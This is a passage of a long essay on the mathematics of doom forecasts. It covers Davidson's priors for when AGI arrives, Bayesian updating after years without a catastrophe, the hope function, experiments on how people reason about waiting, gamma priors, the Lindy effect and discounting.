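Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly the estimate changes. If the chance starts at 1/100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1/1,100 with v = 0.1, 1/200 with v = 1, and 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1.

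To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable achievements had taken. Eleven successes in science and technology had a median completion time of 75 years, but successes are easier to find than failures, so he also made a more cautious estimate of 1/300 a year. Mathematicians had solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a chance below 1/130. He considered all these comparisons weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

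With v = 1, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(N − 1 + n + m). At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The 64 years without AGI had lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so a much lower forecast for 2036 would have to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard.

### Starting dates and clocks

The starting date should be set so that failures before it are only weak evidence about later chances. With a first-year chance of 1/100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises Davidson's figure for 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22%. But an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139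 modern years, and the figure rose to 5%.

Weighting years in this way means measuring time in effort instead of calendar years. If A(t) is the total effort by calendar time t, and F* is the timing distribution over effort, then the distribution over calendar time is F(t) = F*(A(t)). If the hazard per unit of effort is constant, the hazard per year rises as effort per year increases.

In one version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial. He assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, while AI research was growing by about 11%, so one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. The 64 years without AGI then count as 159 and the next 16 count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This method increases the number of past failures as well as future trials, so the probability rises by less than a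 factor of 2.5.

Another version counted each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system as a trial. This version also requires a forecast of how quickly that maximum will grow. With Davidson's central inputs for one variant of the calculation, the resulting probability was 7% if the largest project by 2036 spent $100 million on computing, and 13% if it spent $100 billion.

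Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 were:

| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He then combined the clocks, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and adjusted all the weights for the years that had passed without AGI. His central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. These estimates cover only the arrival of AGI, so a doom forecast based on them would also need the probability that AGI leads to doom and the delay between the two.

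### How forecasts have moved since 2021

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, so that he had a starting estimate to update with other evidence. That estimate falls as time passes without AGI. When he also assumed that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

But forecasts that take account of AI progress have moved to earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave a central date of 2046 for advanced AI, 14 years before the superforecasters' date. Ord quotes a January 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord also cites a later date from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. *Artificial General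 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by April 2026, central estimates from several methods clustered in the 2030s. The review describes the shift towards earlier dates as real and consistent but the methods as immature, partly because few of their predictions have come due. These forecasts also use different milestones, so the gaps between their dates show only roughly how much the forecasters disagree.

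### When a shape carries information

The shape of a timing distribution is informative if the forecaster has reasons for it beyond its fit to the stated dates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), for example, derives its curve from a model in which technological progress speeds up further progress until growth explodes. If the model's parameters are known, the probability of a very long wait falls exponentially. But the returns to research may be only just high enough for an explosion. Allowing for this possibility, the probability of waiting longer than t eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, halving each time t doubles.

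The waiting time in this model is approximately 1/(ε × g), where g is the current growth rate and ε measures how far returns exceed the critical level. With growth of 10% a year, the wait is 20 years if ε is 0.5 and 200 years if ε is 0.05. The long tail comes from uncertainty about ε, so a forecaster who knew ε would have no reason to include a long tail.

A curve with a falling hazard can fit data well even when every underlying hazard is constant. Analysts have fitted Weibull curves to the success of AI agents on tasks of different lengths and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same pattern, because the riskiest tasks tend to fail early and leave the safer ones behind. A falling hazard in a doom forecast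 can likewise come from averaging over possible rates, even if the true rate is constant.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of Davidson's method, called the method's model of repeated trials useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Another replied that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the historical comparisons. Davidson had tested this by supposing that AGI required several separate achievements, while keeping its probability over the first 100 years the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. He expected other reasonable shapes for the distribution to change the answer by less than a factor of two.

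I find this persuasive for 2036, which was 80 years after his starting date, but it would not hold for the first few years of research, when requiring many achievements makes success far less likely. Dora's curves differ in the same way. Any of them will do if she only needs a figure for year 20, but to estimate next year's risk, she has to decide whether there is a safe period or a first step that nobody has yet taken.

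## Updating after years without a catastrophe

Once a forecaster has chosen a credence p and a timing distribution F(t), Bayes' rule fixes how quiet years should change the forecast. If the doom hypothesis H is true, the probability of getting through t years without the catastrophe is S(t). If H is false, and nothing else can cause the catastrophe, that probability is 100%. The Bayes factor for t quiet years is therefore S(t), and:

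odds on H after t quiet years = p/(1 − p) × S(t)

Converting the odds back into a probability gives:

credence after t quiet years = p × S(t) / (1 − p × F(t))

The numerator is the initial probability that H is true and the catastrophe comes after time t. The denominator is the probability of reaching time t without the catastrophe, either because H is false or because the catastrophe is still to come. In a cure model, the same denominator is the share of all patients who have had no event so far. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) cautions that such a model describes proportions in a population and is a poor tool for classifying individual patients. Similarly, a credence of 5% in H after many years without a catastrophe does not settle whether H is false.

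The formula assumes that people can learn from their own survival, which some philosophers dispute.

In the earlier example, the credence was 50% and the dates were spread evenly over 20 years. Quiet years change that forecast as follows:

| Quiet years so far | S(t) | Credence in H | Risk in the next year | Risk in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 42.9% | 2.9% | 14.3% |
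| 10 | 50% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 15 | 25% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this simple case, the credence in H is also the long-run risk, because a catastrophe will eventually happen if H is true. The long-run risk falls with each year without a catastrophe, but the risk in the next year almost doubles before the window closes.

The original forecast can be divided into 20 slices of 2.5%, one for each year, and a 50% probability that the catastrophe never happens. Ten years without a catastrophe remove ten slices, and the remaining 75% is scaled up to 100%. Each remaining slice grows from 2.5% to 3.3%, so the estimated risk for the next year is higher than it was for any single year at the start. The probability of never grows from 50% to 66.7%. The long-run risk falls because all the removed slices were part of the probability of H.

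*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a person deciding how long to persist with a project that may pay off at an unknown time or never. After each step without success, the person divides every remaining probability, including the one for "never", by one minus the probability just ruled out.

Updating once a year gives the same answer as updating once at the end, provided that each update revises the timing distribution as well as the credence in H. After five quiet years in the example, the odds on H are 3 to 4 and 15 possible years remain. Another five quiet years have a probability of 10/15 if H is true, which brings the odds to 1 to 2, or 33.3%. Someone who used the original 75% again for the second five years would get 36%. That figure is too high because, if H is true and the first five years were quiet, the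 probability of a catastrophe in the next five rises from 5/20 to 5/15.

A forecaster can check the result by averaging over the two possible outcomes. At the start, there is a 25% chance of catastrophe within ten years, which would show that H was true, and a 75% chance of ten quiet years, which would lower the credence to 33.3%. The average is 25% × 100% + 75% × 33.3%, or 50%, which equals the original credence. Anyone who agrees that a catastrophe would have confirmed H therefore has to accept that its absence counts at least slightly against H.

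How far the credence in H falls depends on where it started. If half of the timing distribution has passed without a catastrophe, everyone's odds on H halve, but a credence of 10% falls to 5.3%, one of 50% to 33.3%, one of 90% to 81.8%, and one of 99% only to 98%. Someone who was nearly certain of H can therefore update correctly on decades without a catastrophe and remain nearly certain.

If the catastrophe could also happen when H is false, years without one also count slightly against H being false. The Bayes factor becomes S(t)/(1 − B(t)), where B(t) is the background risk, the probability of a catastrophe by time t if H is false. Clara has a 12% credence in the hypothesis that a pandemic will wipe out humanity, and she expects a 75% chance of it happening by 2100 if the hypothesis is true. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, her credence falls to 3.3% without background risk, or to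 3.4% with her background risk of 2%.

### The letter in the desk

Falk and colleagues studied the same calculation using a search for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find them empty.

The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4 to 1. If it is there, the probability of finding the first drawer empty is 7/8, so after finding that drawer empty, you multiply the odds by 7/8 and get 7 to 2.

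| Empty drawers so far | Odds that it is in the desk | Probability that it is in the desk | Probability that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 : 1 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 7 : 2 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 4 : 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1 : 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If i of the n drawers have been searched and found empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk is p(n − i)/(n − ip), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is p/(n − ip). Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. The two are equal when only one drawer is left, because the letter is then either in that drawer or not in the desk.

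Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives five solutions to the problem, one of which needs almost no algebra. That solution replaces the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere with two imaginary locked drawers, making ten equally likely drawers, of which you can open eight. After you find four empty, six drawers remain and you can open four, so the chance that the letter is in one of those four is 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer you open is 1/6.

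The drawer method also works for doom forecasts. In the 20-year example, the 50% probability that no catastrophe ever happens equals the combined probability of the 20 years, so it gets 20 locked drawers, and each year gets one drawer that can open. After ten years without a catastrophe, ten of the yearly drawers remain along with the 20 locked ones. The credence in the doom hypothesis is then 10/30, and the risk in the next year is 1/30. If a catastrophe is more likely in some years than in others, the forecaster gives those years more drawers.

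The awaited event can also be unwelcome. In a Graham Greene novel that Falk and colleagues discuss, Dr Fischer offers six rich guests six Christmas crackers. He says that five hold large cheques and one holds a bomb, but the bomb may be a hoax. One guest, Mrs Montgomery, rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If the bomb has a 50% chance of being real, the risk is 1/12 for the first guest and rises with each cracker that does not explode, to 1/11 for the second guest and 1/7 for the sixth. But before anyone starts, each place in the queue carries the same 1/12 risk, because the bomb may go off before the later guests take their turns.

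Forecasters can also confuse these two kinds of risk. In the 20-year example, the probability of catastrophe in year 20, as judged at the start, is 2.5%, the same as for year one. It rises to 4.8% only after 19 years without a catastrophe. A forecaster can therefore give 2045 no more probability of catastrophe than any other year and still expect the danger to be greater for those who reach it.

Falk and colleagues also describe a geneticist who expected his dean to telephone between 10 and 11 in the morning. He was examining fruit flies that he had put to sleep with ether, and an interruption would let them wake up and escape. By half past ten he was right both to think it less likely that the dean would call at all and to be more nervous about putting the next batch to sleep.

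### When near-term risk rises

Let c be the current credence in H, and h the current hazard given H. Over a short period, near-term risk is approximately c × h per unit of time. Quiet years lower c, so near-term risk can rise during them only if h grows fast enough to offset the decline.

During a brief quiet interval of length dt, the odds on H shrink by a fraction h × dt. The credence shrinks by a smaller fraction, (1 − c) × h × dt, because a change in the odds moves a high probability less than a low one. If h′ is the rate at which the hazard is changing, its proportional growth is h′/h. Near-term risk therefore rises as long as:

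h′/h > (1 − c) × h

After ten quiet years in the 20-year example, the hazard is 10% a year and is growing at a proportional rate of 10% a year. The credence is 1/3, so it is shrinking at 2/3 × 10%, or 6.7% a year. Near-term risk is growing at the difference between these two rates, 3.3% a year.

The same condition follows from a theorem about populations. Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved that the change in a group's average hazard equals the average change in its members' hazards minus the variance of those hazards. The variance is subtracted because the members at highest risk tend to leave first. In one of their examples, half of a group of childless women are married, with a first-birth rate of 0.5 a year, and half are unmarried, with a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance is 0.04, so the average rate among women who are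 still childless falls by 0.02 a year, even though each woman's own rate is rising.

In a doom forecast, two possibilities take the place of the two groups of people. The hazard is h with probability c and zero with probability 1 − c. The average hazard is c × h, the average change is c × h′, and the variance is c × (1 − c) × h². Near-term risk rises if the average change exceeds the variance, which gives the condition above.

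An equivalent form of the condition is often easier to apply. Near-term risk rises unless f(t), the rate at which F(t) grows, is falling by a yearly percentage larger than the near-term risk itself. If the dates are spread evenly, f(t) stays constant until the window closes, so near-term risk rises throughout. If f(t) falls by 1% a year, near-term risk still rises as long as it is above about 1% a year.

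Under a constant hazard, h′ is zero and the condition can never hold. Both long-run and near-term risk then fall, unless H is certain, in which case neither changes. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a drunk man who has picked up one of two similar bunches of keys in the dark and keeps trying keys from it without remembering which ones have failed. Each failure makes it more likely that he has the wrong bunch, but he never runs out of keys to try. If the person searching the desk were equally forgetful, and opened a random drawer each time, the results would be:

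| Failed attempts | In the desk, careful search | Next drawer, careful search | In the desk, forgetful search | Next drawer, forgetful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

The forgetful search lowers the long-run probability more slowly because the searcher often reopens drawers already found empty. An asteroid forecast has the same structure if H implies the same danger every year. Someone who is unsure whether H is true should become a little less worried about the next year after each year without an impact.

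Near-term risk can also rise and then fall, even if the hazard given H always rises. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes a population in which 95% of members have a hazard that starts at zero and grows by 0.2 percentage points a year, and the other 5% are immune. After roughly 44 years, the observed hazard peaks at about 6.4% a year. By year 75 it is below 1%, because almost everyone still present is immune. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that the same effect could explain why divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, in which case the fall would not mean that marriages become stronger after a few difficult years.

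For a doom hypothesis with a 95% credence and the same hazard, near-term risk follows the same curve. The turning point comes when doubt about H grows faster than the danger that H implies, so there would be no turning point if H were certain. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each time he smashes a bust without finding it, he becomes more confident that it is in the next one, reaching 100% when only one is left. Similarly, a forecaster who gives H a credence of 100% can only become more alarmed as quiet years pass.

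### How the shape of the dates changes the result

In 2011, members of an online forum applied the hope function to the creation of human-level AI. They imagined someone who in 2000 was 90% confident that it was possible and assumed that, if so, it would arrive by 2100, with every year equally likely. After 11 years without it, that person's confidence should have fallen only to 88.9%. They then tried other timing distributions, keeping the initial confidence at 90% and the average date at 2050. The same arithmetic applies to a doom hypothesis.

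| Quiet years | Even spread over 100 years | Constant hazard | Five steps in turn | Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 86% | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| 50 | 82% | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| 70 | 73% | 69% | 61% | 17% |
| 80 | 64% | 65% | 47% | 1% |
| 90 | 47% | 60% | 33% | 0.03% |
| 98 | 15% | 56% | 23% | Under 0.01% |

For the first 50 years, the four columns stay within a few points of one another. A person who started at 90% should still be at about 80% after 50 years without a catastrophe. The columns then separate because the distributions spread the remaining probability over different lengths of time. Under H, the bell curve places about 98% of the probability before year 70, while a constant hazard leaves a quarter of it after that year and sets no date by which the event must have happened.

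The width of the bell curve matters as much as its centre. With a standard deviation of 17 years, the credence after 70 quiet years is 52% instead of 17%. The forum members got this width from the 2011 conference survey. One of them noticed that the survey answers were probably overall probabilities, so the members should strictly have divided them by 0.9 before fitting the curve.

Blum and colleagues found a related effect of width in their model of ambitious projects. They represented the date of success as a bell curve centred on step 25 and calculated when a person should give up. The wider the curve, the longer it was worth continuing, although the extra time levelled off.

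The same four distributions give these risks for the next year:

| Quiet years | Even spread over 100 years | Constant hazard | Five steps in turn | Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| 70 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 80 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
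| 90 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 98 | 7.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% | Under 0.01% |

Near-term risk rises throughout with the even spread and falls throughout with the constant hazard. With five steps, it peaks soon after year 60, when the near-term risk and the annual decline in f(t) are both a little over 3%, as the condition requires. With the bell curve, it peaks at about 8.6% just before year 60 and then collapses.

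For a given starting credence in H, the credence after a quiet period depends only on the total probability of catastrophe in that period if H is true, not on how that probability was spread within it. Dora, for example, thought that if H was true there was a 10% chance of catastrophe within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30. If her credence starts at 60%, ten quiet years lower it to 57% whichever curve she has fitted to those points. The choice of curve matters later. After 50 quiet years, her even spread gives a credence of 13% and a 2.6% risk of catastrophe in the next year, while her delayed constant hazard gives a credence of 29% and a risk of only 0.9%. The even spread gives a lower credence but about three times the risk because, on that curve, the catastrophe must happen soon if H is true.

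A quiet period also leaves the credence in H unchanged if the chance of catastrophe during it was zero under H. With the delayed constant hazard, Dora expects no catastrophe for 6.4 years, so six uneventful years should not reassure her at all.

Quiet years are weaker evidence against a catastrophe that people might fail to notice. Falk and colleagues suggest extending the desk problem to a searcher who sometimes overlooks a letter. If the letter is in the desk and the searcher has a 20% chance of missing it in the right drawer, the probability of finding nothing in seven drawers is 1/8 + 7/8 × 20%, or 30%. After such a search, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls only to 55%, compared with 33% after a perfect search. Nobody could overlook an extinction, but people might not recognise a gradual and permanent loss of control. Part of the remaining credence in that kind of catastrophe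 therefore belongs to the possibility that it has already happened.

### How people answer these problems

Falk and colleagues tested whether people update this way without training. Their subjects were 36 psychology undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts and 25 students in their last year of high school. Some questions were about the desk, and others were about a tourist who arrives at a bus stop at 11:30 at night in a city where 60% of routes are still running. If the tourist's bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight.

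Each subject answered two forms, one about the desk and one about the bus. The questions on one form were about the long run (is the letter in the desk, or will the bus come before midnight?), and those on the other were about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Subjects gave numbers on one form, and on the other they said only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Falk and colleagues varied the combinations and the order between subjects.

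Of the 61 subjects, 35 gave a falling long-run probability and 27 gave a rising short-run probability, but only 12 did both. Nobody gave a correct set of three numbers on any form. Similarly, in an earlier trial with problems about an escaped prisoner and a forgetful professor, eight of 42 law students in Jerusalem got both directions right.

Most of the wrong answers came from keeping one number fixed. Of the 122 forms, 43 fitted the assumption that the long-run probability never changes, and 38 fitted the assumption that the probability for each drawer or interval never changes. For the desk, the two assumptions lead to these answers:

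| Empty drawers | Correct: desk / next drawer | Long-run probability held fixed: desk / next drawer | Short-run probability held fixed: desk / next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% / 11% | 80% / 11% | 70% / 10% |
| 4 | 67% / 17% | 80% / 20% | 40% / 10% |
| 7 | 33% / 33% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |

Thirteen subjects held the long-run probability fixed on one form and the short-run probability on the other. This suggests that many people were looking for a number to keep constant but had no settled view of which one.

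Their explanations support that reading. One subject wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Another compared the search to a lottery, in which past losses do not affect the next draw. Falk and colleagues think that such subjects treated the probability as a physical property of the desk, like its colour or size, when it was a measure of what they knew. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that lessons about coin tosses had taught them to ignore earlier results, even when those results were informative.

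A smaller number of subjects ignored the given probabilities. On 17 forms they treated the letter or the bus as certain to be there, and on ten they used 50%. One person calculated that after five minutes of waiting, the bus had an 83% chance of still coming, although the stated chance before the wait was 60%.

A student in Jerusalem who solved both problems had pictured the chance that the letter was elsewhere as two extra places. Falk and colleagues turned this into a new version of the problem with the same probabilities, in which the desk has ten drawers and two are locked. In a first survey, 18 of 54 subjects answered it correctly. In a second, 109 subjects answered both forms of the question; 48 got the long-run probabilities right, and 73 got the short-run ones right.

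None of the 163 subjects solved the original bus problem when they received it next, even though 68 people in the second survey had just solved the matching desk problem. Falk and colleagues suggest that it was hard to see where the locked drawers would go in a story about waiting. The trick does work if you imagine that the bus is certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20, but the tourist will leave at midnight. The chance of catching it then falls from 6/10 to 5/9 after five minutes, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. The subjects' failure is discouraging for forecasters, because a doom forecast resembles the bus problem more than the desk problem.

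Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, found similar difficulties with a problem that has only three possibilities. A bus leaves early 10% of the time and is more than ten minutes late another 10% of the time. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. This rules out the 80% of cases in which the bus comes during those ten minutes. The two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so Fred has a 50% chance of catching it. Across 16 versions of the task, most people answered 10% or 90%. They based their answers on the original percentages, even though the wait had ruled out most of the cases.

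People may do better when they are actually waiting. In *Fragile temporal prediction in patients with schizophrenia is related to minimal self*, patients and a comparison group responded to a target that appeared after either 400 or 1,000 milliseconds. When a target always came, they responded 13 milliseconds faster after the longer wait, as if they knew it had to be close. When a quarter of the trials had no target, they responded 6 milliseconds slower after the longer wait. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2021) describes another experiment on this kind of readiness and concludes that the brain uses separate estimates of whether an event will happen and when.

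People who repeat waits of under a second many times get feedback that no extinction forecaster will ever have. The desk and bus studies are closer to what a forecaster does on paper, though none of them involved a disaster. Falk and colleagues note that waiting for cancer symptoms to return may feel very different from waiting for a friend, even if the probabilities are the same, and say this still needed testing.

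### The same errors in talk about doom

Someone who holds the long-run risk fixed might say, "I gave it 50% ten years ago, and I still do." If the original forecast spread that 50% evenly over 20 years, the person now has to fit all of it into the remaining ten. This gives 5% for the next year, when the correct figure is 3.3%. After 19 quiet years, keeping the risk at 50% gives 50% for the final year, more than ten times the correct 4.8%. The person becomes steadily more alarmed as the end date approaches, without counting the quiet years as evidence.

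A forecaster can reasonably hold the same credence in H after years without a catastrophe if other evidence has raised it by as much as those years lowered it, but the forecaster should be able to say what that evidence was. Moving the end date later also keeps the credence up, but this changes the timing distribution and needs its own justification. Years without a catastrophe cannot on their own show whether H is false or only slower than expected.

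Someone who holds the near-term risk fixed might say that the danger is still 2.5% a year after ten years without a catastrophe, and subtract ten years of that risk from the original 50% to get a remaining risk of 25%. Both figures are too low. They need to be divided by the 75% probability of no catastrophe in the first ten years, which gives 3.3% for the next year and 33.3% for the long run. The mistake can seem like common sense because half of the dangerous period is over, which suggests that half of the danger has passed too.

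If H implies a constant hazard, the same habit leads to the opposite error. Suppose someone has 50% credence in the hypothesis that nuclear weapons carry a 1% chance of human extinction every year. The near-term risk starts at 0.5%. After 80 years without extinction, S(t) is about 45%, the credence has fallen to 31%, and the near-term risk has fallen to 0.31%. Someone who still says 0.5% overstates the risk, because those 80 years have made the hypothesis less likely.

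How strongly years without a catastrophe count against warnings of doom depends on how likely a catastrophe was in those years if the warnings were right. The fact that none came is not always enough to show that the warnings were wrong. Suppose two people each had a 50% credence in a doom hypothesis. One gave it a 90% chance of coming true within a decade if it was correct, and the other gave it 10%. After a quiet decade, the first person's credence should be 9%, and the second person's should be 47%.

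## When the yearly risk is unknown or there are several dangers

A forecaster may be sure that a danger is real without knowing how large it is. For example, nuclear weapons could cause human extinction in any year they exist, but the chance might be 1% a year or 0.01%. The forecaster then needs a credence for each possible yearly risk instead of a single credence in H. The yes-or-no hypothesis is the special case in which one of the possible yearly risks is zero.

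### Averaging over possible rates

Suppose Emil gives equal credence to a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.01%, and thinks that whichever is right will stay constant. The correct risk for the next year is the average, 0.505%. To find humanity's chance of lasting 500 years, Emil has to work out the chance of survival at each rate and then average the results. The chance is 0.7% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one, so the average is 48%. Using the 0.505% risk for every year would wrongly give only 8%.

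Using 0.505% throughout assumes that a new coin toss sets the rate each year. Emil's rate is the same for all 500 years, and there is a 50% chance that it is the low one. When the rate is unknown, averaging the possible rates before calculating survival always understates the chance of surviving more than one year.

Quiet years also change Emil's credences, because they are more likely at the lower rate:

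| Quiet years | Chance of lasting this long, as judged at the start | Credence in 1% a year | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 68% | 27% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 56% | 12% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 45% | Under 0.01% | 0.010% |

The near-term risk falls by a factor of 50, although neither possible hazard changes. It cannot fall below 0.01%, the lowest rate Emil considered possible. His never share is zero, because even at 0.01% a year the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. It would be above zero only if he gave some credence to a hazard of exactly zero, or to one that falls fast enough over time.

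### The gamma case

Most people who are unsure of a rate would not limit themselves to two values. A gamma distribution spreads credence over every rate above zero and keeps the arithmetic simple. (The gamma curve for a catastrophe that needs several steps has the same shape, but it spreads probability over dates.) The starting credence in each rate λ is proportional to:

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The average rate is a/b. If the true rate is λ, the probability of t quiet years is e^(−λt). Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting credence by this probability, which gives:

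λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) × e^(−λt) = λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The expected hazard after t quiet years is therefore:

a/(b + t)

The chance of lasting t years, as judged at the start, is (b/(b + t))^a. Dorsch sets out the same model in *The Lindy Effect* for the lifetime of anything that might fail at an unknown constant rate.

The starting credence works as if the forecaster had already watched for b years and seen a catastrophes. Davidson's formula for the arrival of AGI is the equivalent for separate trials, with a = v and b = N × v. The larger b is, the longer it takes for quiet years to change the estimate. All these forecasters start with an expected hazard of 1% a year:

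| Starting credence | After 100 quiet years | After 900 quiet years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years, as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 50 | 0.33% | 0.05% | 22% |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9% |
| a = 10, b = 1,000 | 0.91% | 0.53% | 0.1% |
| Certain of 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.005% |

When a is 1, humanity always has an even chance of lasting another b + t years. After a long quiet period, b + t is close to the length of that period, as in Gott's rule. The tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures is called the Lindy effect, after an anecdote about comedians' careers. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gets the same long-run result by spreading credence evenly over all rates from zero up to some maximum. The result depends on allowing rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster rules out all rates below some minimum, the expected hazard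 levels off at that minimum, as Emil's does.

### The same mathematics in discounting

Biologists and economists use this calculation to study discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. One reason to discount a promised reward is that it may never arrive. If the hazard is known and constant, the reward loses the same fraction of its value with each month of delay. People in experiments instead behave as if the hazard falls with delay. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that people would behave this way if the hazard were constant but they did not know its size.

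Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, observes that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Standard theory treats this as inconsistent, since after three months the second choice turns into the first. But suppose someone's credence about the hazard follows a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 4 months, which has a mean of 25% a month. The $100 in six months is then worth $40 today, less than the $50 now, while the $100 in nine months is worth $31, more than the $29 that the $50 in three months is worth.

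If the promise is still good after three months, the expected hazard has fallen to 1/7, or 14% a month. The $100 is now six months away and worth $54, so the person still prefers to wait. These choices are consistent, because the person prefers an immediate $50 only when the promise has no track record.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the corresponding point about interest rates. Decisions about climate change or radioactive waste depend on interest rates centuries from now, which nobody knows. Weitzman argued that economists should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today at each possible rate) rather than the rates. At a constant rate r, the discount factor is e^(−rt), which has the same form as a chance of survival. Over t years, the weight of a rate that exceeds the lowest by d shrinks by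 a factor of e^(−dt) relative to the lowest rate's weight, so the effective rate gradually falls to the lowest possible one. By Vaupel and Zhang's theorem, the speed of the fall equals the variance of the rates under the current weights.

The difference matters most over very long periods. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the chances of surviving 10,000 years under each rate, which gives 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4%.

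### Two reasons for a falling hazard

The expected hazard can fall because the danger shrinks or because people learn that it was smaller than they feared. Ord's example of the second is a radioactive particle with an unknown half-life. The longer it goes without decaying, the more stable it probably is, even though the particle has not changed.

The two reasons can lead to identical forecasts. Suppose one person starts with the gamma credence in which a is 1 and b is 100 years. Another is certain that the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls in proportion to 1/(100 + t) as people become more careful. Their forecasts agree for every year, and after 100 quiet years both put the near-term risk at 0.5% a year. But the first person now thinks the hazard in the early years was only about 0.5% a year, while the second still thinks it started at 1% and that humanity was lucky. If people became careless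 again, the second person would expect the hazard to go back up.

If there were many similar objects, we could examine each one to see which explanation was right. There is only one humanity, so years without a catastrophe cannot show which is right. Anyone who says the world has become safer needs separate evidence of what changed, such as a treaty or a better warning system.

The expected hazard can fall while the real hazard rises. Ord considers a hazard that grows in proportion to time but whose scale is unknown. Long survival suggests the scale is small. This eventually outweighs the growth, so the expected hazard falls roughly as 2/t. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

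### The time of perils

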